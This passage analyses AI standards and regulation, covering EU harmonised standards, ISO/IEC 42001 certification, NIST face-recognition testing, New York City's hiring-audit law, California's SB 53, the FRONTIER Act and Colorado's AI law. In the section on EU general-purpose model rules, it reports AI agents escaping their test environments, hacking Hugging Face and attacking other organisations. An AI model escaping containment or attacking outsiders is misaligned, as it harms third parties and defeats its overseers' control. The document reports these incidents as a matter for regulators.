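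The European Commission replied by citing a survey of JTC 21's working groups, launched by the committee's inclusiveness group in March 2025. In the survey, civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. This is some evidence against simple domination by industry, but it isn't conclusive, because the results are on a private platform and the combined figure could hide a very small number of civil society experts. An "independent" might also be a consultant with corporate clients, which is why the campaigners wanted clients named.

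A headcount is also a poor measure of influence. A company can pay an engineer to attend every meeting and write the first draft of each clause, while a charity's expert may attend only one meeting in three. The committee could measure influence better by publishing how many changes each type of organisation proposed and how many of those the committee accepted.

The Commission could not check the affiliations itself because the platform lists only the national body that appointed each expert. The standards bodies' code of conduct also forbids participants from revealing, without consent, who said what in a meeting unless the official minutes record it.

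The Commission defended industry's role by saying that the work needs technical knowledge and that companies are the main users of the standards. It also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest, because those rules would exclude companies that make AI. This is a good argument against banning conflicts of interest, but it does not apply to the request for disclosure, since publishing an engineer's employer would not stop the engineer from taking part.

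The standards bodies' finances are a more serious obstacle. CEN and CENELEC's members sell standards, and the Commission argues that releasing preparatory documents would harm their commercial interests. In 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that the public must have access to finished harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* notes that the court did not decide whether the same applies to minutes and lists of participants.

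The Ombudsman closed the case on November 25, 2026, and found no maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies to account, reviewed the substance of their work and was trying to involve more of civil society. The Ombudsman still encouraged the Commission to press those bodies for more openness and suggested how. The Ombudsman was judging the Commission's conduct, so the finding doesn't show that the committee is balanced. The suggestions don't bind CEN and CENELEC, which are private organisations, but the Commission could make openness a condition of its grants to them.

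### Whether committees should decide acceptable risk

Membership matters more because the committee's decisions are not purely technical. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the letter that opened the inquiry, observed that CEN and CENELEC also face "broader discretionary choices" about safety and fundamental rights. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 10% of qualified men and 13% of qualified women. An engineer can measure that gap, but deciding whether it is small enough to allow requires a judgment about fairness that affects who gets a job.

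There is a reasonable case for letting the committee set the limit. The AI Act sets only general requirements, so if the standard gives no limit, each company will choose its own. Committees have made similar decisions about electrical goods and machinery for decades, and their members know what a test can measure and what a stricter limit would cost. Governments also keep some control, because the Commission can refuse to list a standard, and the European Parliament or a member state can object to one after it is listed.

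These controls are weaker than they look. The Commission says it may not interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the text follows the proper procedure and matches the law. If the law is general, a lenient limit and a strict one might both match it. The comparison with electrical goods is also limited. Everyone who uses a kettle wants to avoid a shock, but a hiring tool can save an employer money while its mistakes harm rejected applicants. Those applicants are unlikely to have anyone on the committee and can't vote its members out.

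It would be better to divide the work. The committee should decide how to measure the gap, how many people to test and how to report the result. Legislators, or a regulator who answers to them, should decide how large a gap to allow. If they haven't, the committee could describe two or three possible limits, estimate how many people each would affect and ask the Commission to choose. This would take longer, and politicians may prefer to leave an unpopular number to experts. But a disputed limit is more likely to survive if the people who chose it had the authority to.

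### A vague requirement and a testable one

The Commission's checklist for harmonised standards shows what a good requirement needs. It should leave no room for arbitrary choices, come with tests that other people can repeat and concern the product, not the competence or resources of the company that makes it. This requirement for a diagnostic model would fail:

> The provider shall use data that are sufficiently representative of patients.

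A company could pass by showing that 40% of its data came from older women. Another tester could fail the same model because all those women attended one hospital. Neither would have to find out how many diagnoses the model misses. A testable version could read:

> The provider shall test the system on at least 1,000 confirmed cases of the disease in each age and sex group that its instructions cover. The cases shall come from at least three hospitals that supplied no training data. The provider shall publish the share of cases that the system misses in each group. No group's share may exceed the limit that the health regulator has set.

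Suppose the regulator's limit is 8%, and the model misses 6% of cases among younger men and 12% among older women. The model fails, and any competent tester with the same cases would reach the same result. With 1,000 cases, the margin of error on the 12% figure is about two percentage points, so chance is unlikely to explain the failure.

The testable version is harder to meet. A model that covers four groups would need 4,000 confirmed cases. A small company may be unable to collect that many, and for a rare disease that many may not exist. The committee could accept fewer cases and a wider margin of error for rare diseases, or hospitals could build a shared test set that every developer pays to use.

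## Testing and certifying against a standard

After a standard is published, somebody has to check whether companies follow it, and companies need a reason to care about the result. Studies of other industries suggest that standards work better when outsiders do the checking and failure has consequences, although much of this evidence is weaker than it looks. In AI, ISO/IEC 42001 certificates cover a company's procedures, while NIST's face-recognition tests measure the products.

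### How a voluntary standard gains force

In the EU, a listed harmonised standard gets its force mainly from the *presumption of conformity* that comes with following it. According to the European Commission, this presumption shifts the burden of proof onto public authorities. For example, if a regulator doubts the quality control at a company that makes a hiring tool, and the company follows EN 18286, the regulator has to show what is wrong. A company that designed its own quality control system would instead have to explain how that system meets the AI Act.

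The presumption covers only what the standard covers. EN 18286 covers quality management, so following it creates no presumption that the hiring tool is accurate. Some documents from the same committee create no presumption at all, such as a planned guide to the AI Act standards described in StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*.

Where the law doesn't require organizations to follow a standard, the pressure to do so comes from customers and insurers. CEN-CENELEC's *IFAN publishes full report of International Standards Users Survey 2025* describes a survey of 861 users of standards. They adopted standards mainly for quality and safety, but cited regulation and supplier requirements as reasons for everyday use. Insurers can also reward compliance. Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme for basic computer security, comes with free cyber insurance.

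### Who does the checking

A *conformity assessment* is the check, by the maker or an outside body, that a product or organisation meets stated requirements.

| Method | Who checks | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | The company | The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme in the 1990s | The company can overstate its performance |
| Outside certification | An independent body, which the company usually pays | ISO/IEC 42001 | The certifier may not want to lose a customer |
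| Government testing | A public agency, using its own data | NIST's face-recognition tests | The agency can test only what it knows how to measure |

Some schemes combine self-assessment with outside verification. At the basic level of Cyber Essentials, a company assesses its own firewalls and other controls, and an outsider verifies its answers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Urges Organizations to Get Cyber Essentials Certified*. A law can also require an outside check, as New York City's does for bias in hiring tools.

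The AI Act relies heavily on self-assessment. For most of the listed high-risk uses, including hiring, the company providing the system checks its own compliance. For biometric systems such as face recognition, a company can do this only if it has followed harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise it must go to a *notified body*, an outside assessor approved by a national authority.

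### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate establishes

An auditor for ISO/IEC 42001 checks whether an organisation has an AI policy, gives named people responsibility for it, assesses the risks of its AI systems, monitors those systems and corrects problems. The certificate is evidence that staff were following these procedures when the auditor visited.

Certification against a management standard is little evidence of how well a particular model performs, because the standard sets no maximum error rate and the auditor doesn't have to test the model's answers. A certified supplier of a benefits chatbot should have a process for handling complaints about wrong answers in Spanish, but the chatbot could still get 30% of its Spanish answers wrong.

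The certificate may also cover only part of a company. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, obtained one in November 2024 for four services: Bedrock, Q Business, Textract and Transcribe. An auditor returned a year later and reported no problems. Customers of other AWS services can't rely on that certificate. Bedrock also offers models from other companies, and AWS's certificate doesn't show how those companies trained them. A buyer should ask which services the certificate covers and which of the standard's controls the company excluded as not applicable.

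The quality of the auditor also matters. *ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (iTeh Standards, 2025) sets requirements for bodies that certify organisations to ISO/IEC 42001, but it appeared only in July 2025, so the earliest certificates predate it.

Nobody seems to have published a reliable count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) gives worldwide totals for 16 other management standards, including 1,474,118 certificates for ISO 9001 on quality and 96,709 for ISO/IEC 27001 on information security. Even these totals need care, since the ISO 9001 figure rose 76% from 837,978 a year earlier, probably because of a change in who reported their certificates.

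No study appears to have tested whether ISO/IEC 42001 makes AI systems safer or more accurate. The best available evidence comes from older standards, and most of it compares companies that chose to get certified with companies that didn't.

### Why certified firms can look safer

Suppose careful firms each have two security incidents a year and other firms each have six. A certificate costs a careful firm little, because it already does most of what the standard requires, so only careful firms get one. Certified firms then have a third as many incidents as the rest, even if certification makes no firm more secure.

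This problem, called *selection*, can also exaggerate a real benefit or hide one.

| Who gets certified | Incidents before | Incidents after | Incidents at uncertified firms | How certified firms look | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful firms | 2 | 2 | 6 | Three times safer | None |
| Careful firms | 2 | 1.5 | 6 | Four times safer | 25% fewer incidents |
| Careless firms | 6 | 4 | 2 | Half as safe | 33% fewer incidents |

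Comparing each firm with its own past removes much of the error but not all, because a firm may already be improving for other reasons when it seeks a certificate.

A certificate can help a buyer identify careful firms even if getting it doesn't make a firm more careful. Suppose certified firms have two incidents a year and uncertified firms have six. A city that hires only certified suppliers then gets firms with fewer incidents. But if the government made every firm get the same certificate, the number of incidents would stay the same and the city could no longer use the certificate to tell which firms are careful. Evidence that certified firms perform better is therefore a good reason to prefer them as suppliers, but not enough to justify a law that requires certification.

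### The record in other industries

The US chemical industry launched Responsible Care in 1989, after disasters such as the one in Bhopal, India, damaged its reputation. Members of its trade association agreed to follow more than 100 management practices. None of these set a limit on pollution, and a company could have met the rule on reducing waste by using less office paper. Members graded themselves, and the association had not expelled anyone for failing to comply.

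King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each facility's emissions by how dangerous the chemicals were:

weighted emissions = Σ (pounds released ÷ reportable quantity)

The reportable quantity is the smallest accidental spill that a company must report. It is one pound for a highly toxic chemical such as arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counts 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. King and Lenox then compared each facility's total with the amount they would expect from a facility of its size and type.

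Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to join, as in the last row of the selection table. After joining, members improved more slowly than non-members. This difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, partly because few firms joined or left during the period. The study is therefore better evidence that the programme failed to help than that it did harm. The industry's total weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade. The decline sped up after 1990, mainly among non-members, possibly because the programme drew public attention to them.

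ISO 14001, a standard for environmental management, has a better record. It doesn't limit pollution either, but an outside auditor has to approve each certificate. In *Covenants with weak swords* (2005), Potoski and Prakash studied over 3,000 US facilities with major sources of air pollution and found that certified ones cut their emissions more than others, even after statistical controls. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, their study of about 3,700 facilities found that certification also improved compliance with government regulations. Other researchers have had mixed results, and controls can't fully account for managers who care about pollution and would have reduced it anyway.

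*Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) matched companies that adopted ISO 9001 with similar ones that did not, in a sample of nearly 1,000 from California. Adopters were far less likely to go out of business, and those that survived had faster growth in sales, employment and payroll. These are good results for the companies and their workers, but they don't show that the companies' products improved. Many customers buy only from certified suppliers, so a certificate could increase sales without any change in quality. Matching also can't rule out that ambitious companies were both more likely to adopt the standard and more likely to grow.

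According to the UK government's *Cyber Essentials 10 years on*, the minister for cybersecurity said in 2024 that the government could "now prove" the Cyber Essentials scheme worked, because organisations with the certificate were 92% less likely to make an insurance claim. The NCSC, Britain's cybersecurity agency, acknowledges that the figure came from the provider of the free insurance included with the certificate.

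Selection alone could explain the whole gap only if uncertified organisations were already 12.5 times as likely as certified ones to claim on their insurance. That seems a large difference, and basic controls do block common attacks, so part of the effect is probably real. But the two groups may have insurance for very different reasons. Certified organisations can get it free, while others have to buy it, and those that expect trouble have more reason to buy.

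The government also commissioned an independent study, Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024). It found that the scheme protects organisations of all sizes, according to the UK government's *Cyber Essentials scheme*. But few organisations have joined. The Record reported that just over 31,000 of the more than five million eligible organisations held a certificate in February 2024. The government could offer free certification to a random sample of the rest and compare their later claims with everyone else's, which would come much closer to the proof the minister described.

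### Why outside checks and penalties seem to matter

A company that cares only about money will skip the work a standard requires if

saving from skipping it > chance that someone notices × loss if they do

Suppose a developer can save $200,000 by skipping its safety tests and would lose $1 million in contracts if anyone found out. If the chance of discovery is 5%, the expected loss is $50,000, so the developer skips the tests. At 25%, the expected loss is $250,000, and the tests become worthwhile. Inspections and penalties therefore achieve little without each other.

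Responsible Care had neither strong inspections nor real penalties in the 1990s, so poor performers could join to improve their image, and members could do less once they had joined. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) treats both as general problems of self-regulation. Trade associations can't easily solve them alone, because competition law often restricts how far rival companies may punish one another.

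The US nuclear industry did better. Its Institute of Nuclear Power Operations inspected plants and could pass its findings to the federal regulator. The institute did so twice, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders". The chemical industry has since moved in this direction. Responsible Care now requires third-party audits, according to the American Chemistry Council's *Driving Safety & Sustainability for the Chemical Industry*.

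These comparisons are only suggestive, because the schemes differ in much more than their inspections. The nuclear industry had few companies and little competition, unlike AI. The better results for ISO 14001 may also be partly due to the kind of company that applied. Still, a buyer who relies on AI certificates can, at low cost, make it more likely that suppliers meet the standard by paying them only while they stay certified and hiring a second auditor to recheck a few at random.

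### NIST's face-recognition tests

For face recognition, NIST instead measures the product itself. Any developer in the world can submit software for free. NIST runs it on photographs the developer has never seen and publishes the results under the developer's name. Developers submit the software in a form that hides how it works, so they don't have to reveal their methods to competitors.

*Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2018) reports an exact repeat of a 2013 test in which software had to find a person in a database of police photographs of 1.6 million people.

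| How the software could fail | Best result, October 2013 | Best result, June 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| The right person was not its top choice | 4.1% | 0.23% |
| The right person was not in its top 20 | 2.9% | 0.15% |
| It missed the right person when set to give a false match in only 1 in 1,000 searches for people not in the database | 9.7% | 1.6% |

Face recognition software has continued to improve. The French developer Idemia claims, in asmag, that by 2026 it had cut its errors in one NIST test by more than 40% since its 2025 submission. In *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) lists the main remaining causes of error as very poor photographs, ageing over many years, injury and the faces of children. One 2024 algorithm missed 15.5% of the women and girls whose earlier photograph was taken ten years before, in their early teens.

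### How much the tests contributed

NIST's test results suggest that face recognition improved mainly because developers replaced their older methods with deep neural networks between 2013 and 2018. These networks use large sets of images to learn which features distinguish one face from another. NIST believes that its tests also "fostered improvements".

NIST had also tested face recognition before that change, when progress was much slower. Four research groups that took part in both 2010 and 2013 cut their errors by between 10% and almost 30%, according to NIST. Even a 30% cut over three years is about 11% a year, whereas the best miss rate then fell by about 46% a year until 2018. If the tests had caused all the earlier progress and the same pace had continued, the best miss rate in 2018 would have been about 2.4% instead of 0.23%.

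The tests may still have helped neural networks spread in face recognition. By 2018, at least 28 developers had beaten the best result from 2013, and a company that kept its old software could drop in a public ranking. But neural networks were already well known, and researchers had other public benchmarks for faces, so most companies would probably have switched anyway. There is no similar market without the tests to compare against, so we don't know how much of the improvement they caused.

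The tests' value to buyers is much clearer. Error rates in 2018 ranged from a few tenths of a percent to more than 50%, depending on the algorithm and the task. Regardless of what had made the best products good, a police force or passport office could use the results to avoid the worst ones.

### Differences between groups of people

A low average error rate can hide large differences between groups. In its 2019 report on demographic effects in face recognition, NIST found that the rate of false positives, in which software matches images of two different people, often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100. The rate of missed matches often varied by a factor of less than three.

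Differences in face recognition error rates between demographic groups depend heavily on the product. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) describes one algorithm that produced about 200 times as many false positives for East Asian women as for Eastern European women. With another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of Eastern European women. Part of the 200-fold gap came from the database, which held 94,115 East Asian women and only 27,994 Eastern European women, so searches for East Asian women had more chances to produce a false match. Adjusting proportionally for the database reduces the gap to roughly 60 times. Both algorithms searched the same database, so the difference between them comes from the software.

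NIST now publishes these gaps for each algorithm, and companies advertise their scores. Biometric Update's *Idemia claims fairest facial verification among most accurate algorithms* reports that Idemia called its software more than twice as fair as its 20 most accurate competitors. This is some evidence that publishing test results can make companies compete on fairness, though Idemia's claim doesn't show why its software improved.

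Better software also doesn't prevent people from misusing it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts, as of March 2026, at least nine wrongful arrests in the United States linked to false matches. Police often set the software to return a fixed number of candidates, even if the resemblance is weak. If the suspect isn't in the database, every candidate is wrong, and only the officer who reviews the list can prevent a mistake.

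NIST's accuracy scores for facial recognition don't measure the work of the officer who reviews the candidate matches, and NIST's Patrick Grother stresses that the tests are not a certification. A management-system standard could be more useful. It could require the police to train reviewers, record how they reached each decision and find independent evidence before making an arrest. An outside auditor could check a random sample of cases, including those in which the reviewer rejected every candidate.

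## Writing and enforcing binding rules

A binding rule works only if the regulator can tell which companies it covers and whether they obey. New York City struggled with both when it regulated hiring software in 2023. The EU and California now have binding rules for the most capable AI models, though there is little evidence yet of how well developers comply.

### Whom to cover

Legislators can define a law's scope by what people use a system for or by who develops it. Colorado's new AI law takes the first approach, which suits harms that depend on the setting. It applies to software that influences decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans and health care. Laws on *frontier models*, the most capable ones, apply to the developer instead, because a model that could help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous in any setting.

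A law on frontier AI must define which models it covers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of frontier rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, shows that many laws and bills do this by the number of calculations used to train a model. Some also consider the developer's size.

| Law or bill | Calculations used in training | Other test |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, basic duties | At least 10²³ | None |
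| EU AI Act, strictest duties | At least 10²⁵ | The Commission can add smaller models |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, main duties | More than 10²⁶ | Developer's yearly revenue of at least $500 million |
| FRONTIER Act (US House bill, July 2026 version), highest tier | More than 10²⁶ | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development in three years |

Before training starts, a developer knows roughly how many calculations it will use, so it can tell whether the law will apply. But that number is only a rough guide to how dangerous a model is. In 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill, he warned that small, specialised models might be just as dangerous as large ones.

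The choice of threshold also affects how many models a rule covers. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that three models were above 10²⁶ calculations and about fifteen were between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. California's 10²⁶ threshold therefore left out about five in six of the models that passed the EU's 10²⁵ threshold. Developers often keep these numbers secret, so both counts are probably too low.

A revenue threshold exempts start-ups from the paperwork, but it would also exempt a laboratory that had raised billions from investors and sold very little. Regulators should be able to bring such a developer or model under the rules by name, as the European Commission can.

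### What to require

A law can make a company publish information, submit to an audit, reach a set result or get permission before it releases a product.

| Requirement | Example | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | SB 53's published safety frameworks | Works before anyone agrees on what is safe | A company can disclose poor practice and continue |
| Audit | Illinois's SB 315 | An outsider can catch false claims | The auditor may check only the company's own plan |
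| Performance level | Limits on car exhaust | Engineers can choose the cheapest method | Somebody has to measure the harm and choose a limit |
| Prior approval | The MONITOR Act, a US Senate bill | Can prevent a release that nobody could undo | Delay, and heavy reliance on the official who decides |

Requiring disclosure is a sensible first step when officials don't know how common a problem is. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that since October 2026, Connecticut employers have had to state in certain layoff notices whether AI played a part. The notices could help legislators decide whether to do more, though they won't prevent layoffs themselves.

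SB 53 also gives disclosure some legal force. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows that framework, according to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025). A developer breaks the law if it promises to test whether each of its models can help with weapons, skips a test and claims to have run it. Skipping a test it never promised would not break this rule, so companies have a reason to promise less.

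The FRONTIER Act tries to solve this problem with two checks. An auditor would confirm that each large developer follows its own framework. For the largest developers, a government-licensed private body called an *independent verification organisation* would also judge whether the framework is good enough. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress’s Best* argues that this is better than writing detailed technical standards into the statute, because verifiers can change their methods as AI changes.

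According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), which describes the July version, a developer must reduce catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. Two competent verifiers could disagree completely about whether a developer had met this test. A hiring law could set a much clearer limit, such as the largest acceptable gap between men's and women's chances of getting an interview.

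Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues for prior approval because the United States already vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public. The comparison supports checking products early, but drug regulators can rely on clinical trials with established methods. An official who has to approve an AI model without an agreed test could block it for political reasons or approve it under pressure. The case for prior approval is strongest when a developer plans to publish a model's weights.

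### Who checks

Legislators have found it hard to keep outside checks in their bills. CSIS found that drafts of both SB 53 and the RAISE Act required them, but the final laws did not. Illinois kept its requirement. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also asks for outside evaluation, but developers can skip it if their model is similar to one already considered safe or if they can't find a qualified evaluator.

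A government can do the checking itself if it pays for enough staff. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, has a budget of $15 million, according to Third Way. It has agreements to test models from five companies before release. Even if it spent its whole budget on this testing, it would have only $3 million a year for each company.

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) examines a proposal that would require CAISI to evaluate each frontier model but give it no power to block one. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, so the requirement's effect would depend on whether CAISI had enough staff to finish evaluations on time. The paper also points out that with roughly five frontier developers to assess, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new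 private testing industry.

Supporters of private verifiers reply that specialist firms have more expertise and capacity. But under the FRONTIER Act each developer would hire its own verifier, which creates the same conflict of interest as commercial certification. The bill's July version would have Congress's auditor report each year on whether the verifiers were independent. Having the regulator assign a verifier to each developer and collect the fee itself would be safer, because a strict verifier wouldn't lose customers.

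### Setting the penalty

A large company can usually save more by breaking a rule than a small one can, so a fixed maximum fine deters it less. The table applies three maximum fines to a developer with yearly sales of $20 billion.

| Law or bill | Maximum fine | For this developer |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of yearly sales | $600 million |
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or 0.005% of sales |
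| FRONTIER Act, July version | $1 million per violation per day | $90 million after 90 days |

State laws on frontier AI cap liability at $1 million to $3 million, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. A daily fine works better for a continuing breach, because the company saves money by stopping sooner.

A regulator can also stop a company from using or selling a product. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The developer could demand a fast hearing, where the government would have to justify the order.

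Companies may prefer a clear statute to the present arrangement. In June 2026 the federal government used export controls to stop non-US citizens from using two Anthropic models. LawAI, which studies law and AI, objects to controlling releases with powers that Congress created for other purposes and that give the company no due process. A clear statute could restrict dangerous models and also protect developers from arbitrary orders.

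### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The audit's main measure is the *impact ratio*:

impact ratio = share of a group that the tool selects ÷ share of the most-selected group that it selects

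If a tool recommends 30% of male applicants and 24% of female applicants, the impact ratio for women is 24 ÷ 30, or 0.8. The law sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool, although the figure might help a rejected applicant sue under discrimination law.

Few employers published anything at first. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites a count of only 19 audits in the law's first six months, and explains that the count is hard to interpret because employers have complete discretion to decide whether the law covers them.

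A company with no audit on its website may not use hiring software, may use it but have decided that the law doesn't apply because its managers make the real decisions, or may be breaking the law. Job applicants can't tell which, so nobody can turn the number of published audits into a compliance rate. The law also gives cautious employers a reason to decide that they are exempt, since publishing a poor ratio increases the risk of a lawsuit, while publishing nothing seldom has consequences.

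Auditors had a lot of discretion too. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that the city's rules left them to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025), Galdon Clavell and González Sendino of the auditing company Eticas.ai list data reliability and the coverage of demographic groups among the problems they met. They were also promoting their own compliance software, but their concerns are plausible, because an impact ratio can't be accurate if the records of applicants' race and sex are wrong.

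In December 2025 New York State's comptroller published an audit of how New York City enforced Local Law 144. The auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible violations, whereas the city had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The 17 were only possible violations, and 32 companies are too few to give a citywide rate, but the gap is very large given that both sets of officials were looking for the same thing.

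DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller judged enforcement "ineffective". The city's consumer and worker protection department had particular trouble enforcing the law when employers hadn't disclosed that they used AI, according to the comptroller's summary, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reprinted. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the department handled complaints inconsistently and did little to look for violations itself. Complaints were unlikely to reveal much, because applicants can't complain about software they don't know an employer is using. The department has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations.

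Higher fines alone would not fix this. If the city notices one violation in 17 and an employer saves $20,000 by skipping the audit, the fine would have to exceed $340,000 to deter it. If the city noticed half of violations, a fine of just over $40,000 would be enough.

The city could find violations more easily if it required every employer above a certain size to file a short signed statement each year that either names its hiring software or declares that it uses none. The city could then check a random sample against the software companies' customer lists and fine employers for false statements. Employers without such software would spend a few minutes on the form, and failing to file could no longer be taken to mean that an employer uses none. The law should also set an impact ratio below which the employer must justify the software or stop using it.

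### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems, but its rules for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Every provider of a model above the lower threshold must keep technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Providers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attack.

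These duties are broad, and the voluntary code of practice supplies the detail. For example, it gives a provider two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other harms, such as damage to health or property.

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties since August 2, 2026. It can investigate providers, fine them and restrict the sale of their models. Its first major test concerns AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic that got out of their test environments that summer. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three other organisations. In October the Commission asked both developers for information, including whether the agents had affected any organisation in the EU.

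Formal investigations could open in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources and cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that officials were assessing the companies' replies.

The Commission's case may depend on an exemption for research. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers have questioned whether the AI Act covers these incidents, because they happened during testing. The argument for the Commission is that the companies failed to assess risks properly, even if the models were still in the laboratory. If the Act does not cover such incidents, it has a serious gap, since a model with internet access can harm outsiders before anyone sells it. A law for frontier models should expressly cover internal use, as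 the July version of the FRONTIER Act does.

### California and New York

SB 53's main duties have applied since January 1, 2026, according to Kilpatrick Townsend (2025). Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Every three months, large developers must also send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, according to the National Law Review. This requirement partly fills a gap that may exist in EU rules.

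The law also bars developers from using contracts or retaliation to stop staff who manage critical risks from reporting dangers to the authorities, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Regulators need such reports because outsiders can't see when a company has failed to run a test. New York's legislators removed similar protections from the RAISE Act, a decision CSIS calls a missed opportunity. The act allows 72 hours to report most incidents and takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to AI Law Tracker.

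Little is known about compliance with SB 53. The state's first anonymised reports on incidents are not due until 2027. CSIS cites a 2025 Oxford comparison that found considerable agreement between companies' published safety frameworks and the EU code, but this agreement doesn't show that regulation changed the companies' behaviour. The bills that became law were mostly modest and copied what leading developers already did, and stricter bills failed. A better test would be whether developers that had been doing less than the leaders have started to do more.

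### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but never put it into effect. A narrower law, SB 26-189, replaced it on May 14, 2026, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026). The new law and California's privacy rules on automated decisions are both due to take effect on January 1, 2027. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) calls that date the real start of compliance for automated decision technology.

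The law avoids some of New York City's mistakes. A September 2026 article in Yam News describes its main duties. An organisation must tell people before it uses software to help make an important decision about them, so applicants know about the software and can complain about it. If the result is unfavourable, the organisation has 30 days to explain the decision and the software's part in it. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for a meaningful human review.

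The hardest question is again which software the law covers. It applies to tools that "materially influence" a decision, and the attorney general has asked for comments on a low and a high threshold for that phrase. The low one would be better, because a ranking can determine who gets an interview even if a manager makes the final choice. Letting each employer decide whether its software is covered would repeat New York's problem.

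Enforcement is weaker. People can't sue under the law, and until 2030 a company generally has 60 days to correct a violation before the attorney general can penalise it, unless the violation was deliberate or repeated. The correction period helps small firms that make honest mistakes, but it also lets a company wait to comply until somebody catches it.

The start date may change. Mills reports that Colorado suspended enforcement after xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in April over the old law. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology and banking groups have asked for more time to comply.

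### Federal attempts to override state laws

Developers complain that laws that differ from state to state are expensive to follow, and the Trump administration wants a single, light set of national rules. So far it has pursued this through legislation, lawsuits and the threat of withholding grants.

| Date | Proposal | Effect on state laws | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Clause in a budget bill | Would have blocked state AI laws for ten years | Congress dropped it |
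| December 2025 | Executive order | Set up a task force to sue states and threatened their federal funding | States kept passing AI laws |
| June 2026 | House draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan | Would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years | The FRONTIER Act followed |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Would have overridden state rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports | The revised bill lets states be stricter |
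| September 2026 | Senate draft | Would have overridden state AI laws | Had not become law by early December |

The threat to withhold grants goes back to the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when deciding where to spend AI money. As with any funding condition, its force depends on how much the state values the money compared with the law. A state that expects $5 million in AI grants has little reason to repeal a law its voters want, but a state that could lose $500 million for broadband might repeal it. Courts generally expect Congress to state conditions on federal grants clearly, so an agency that later adds its own risks losing in court.

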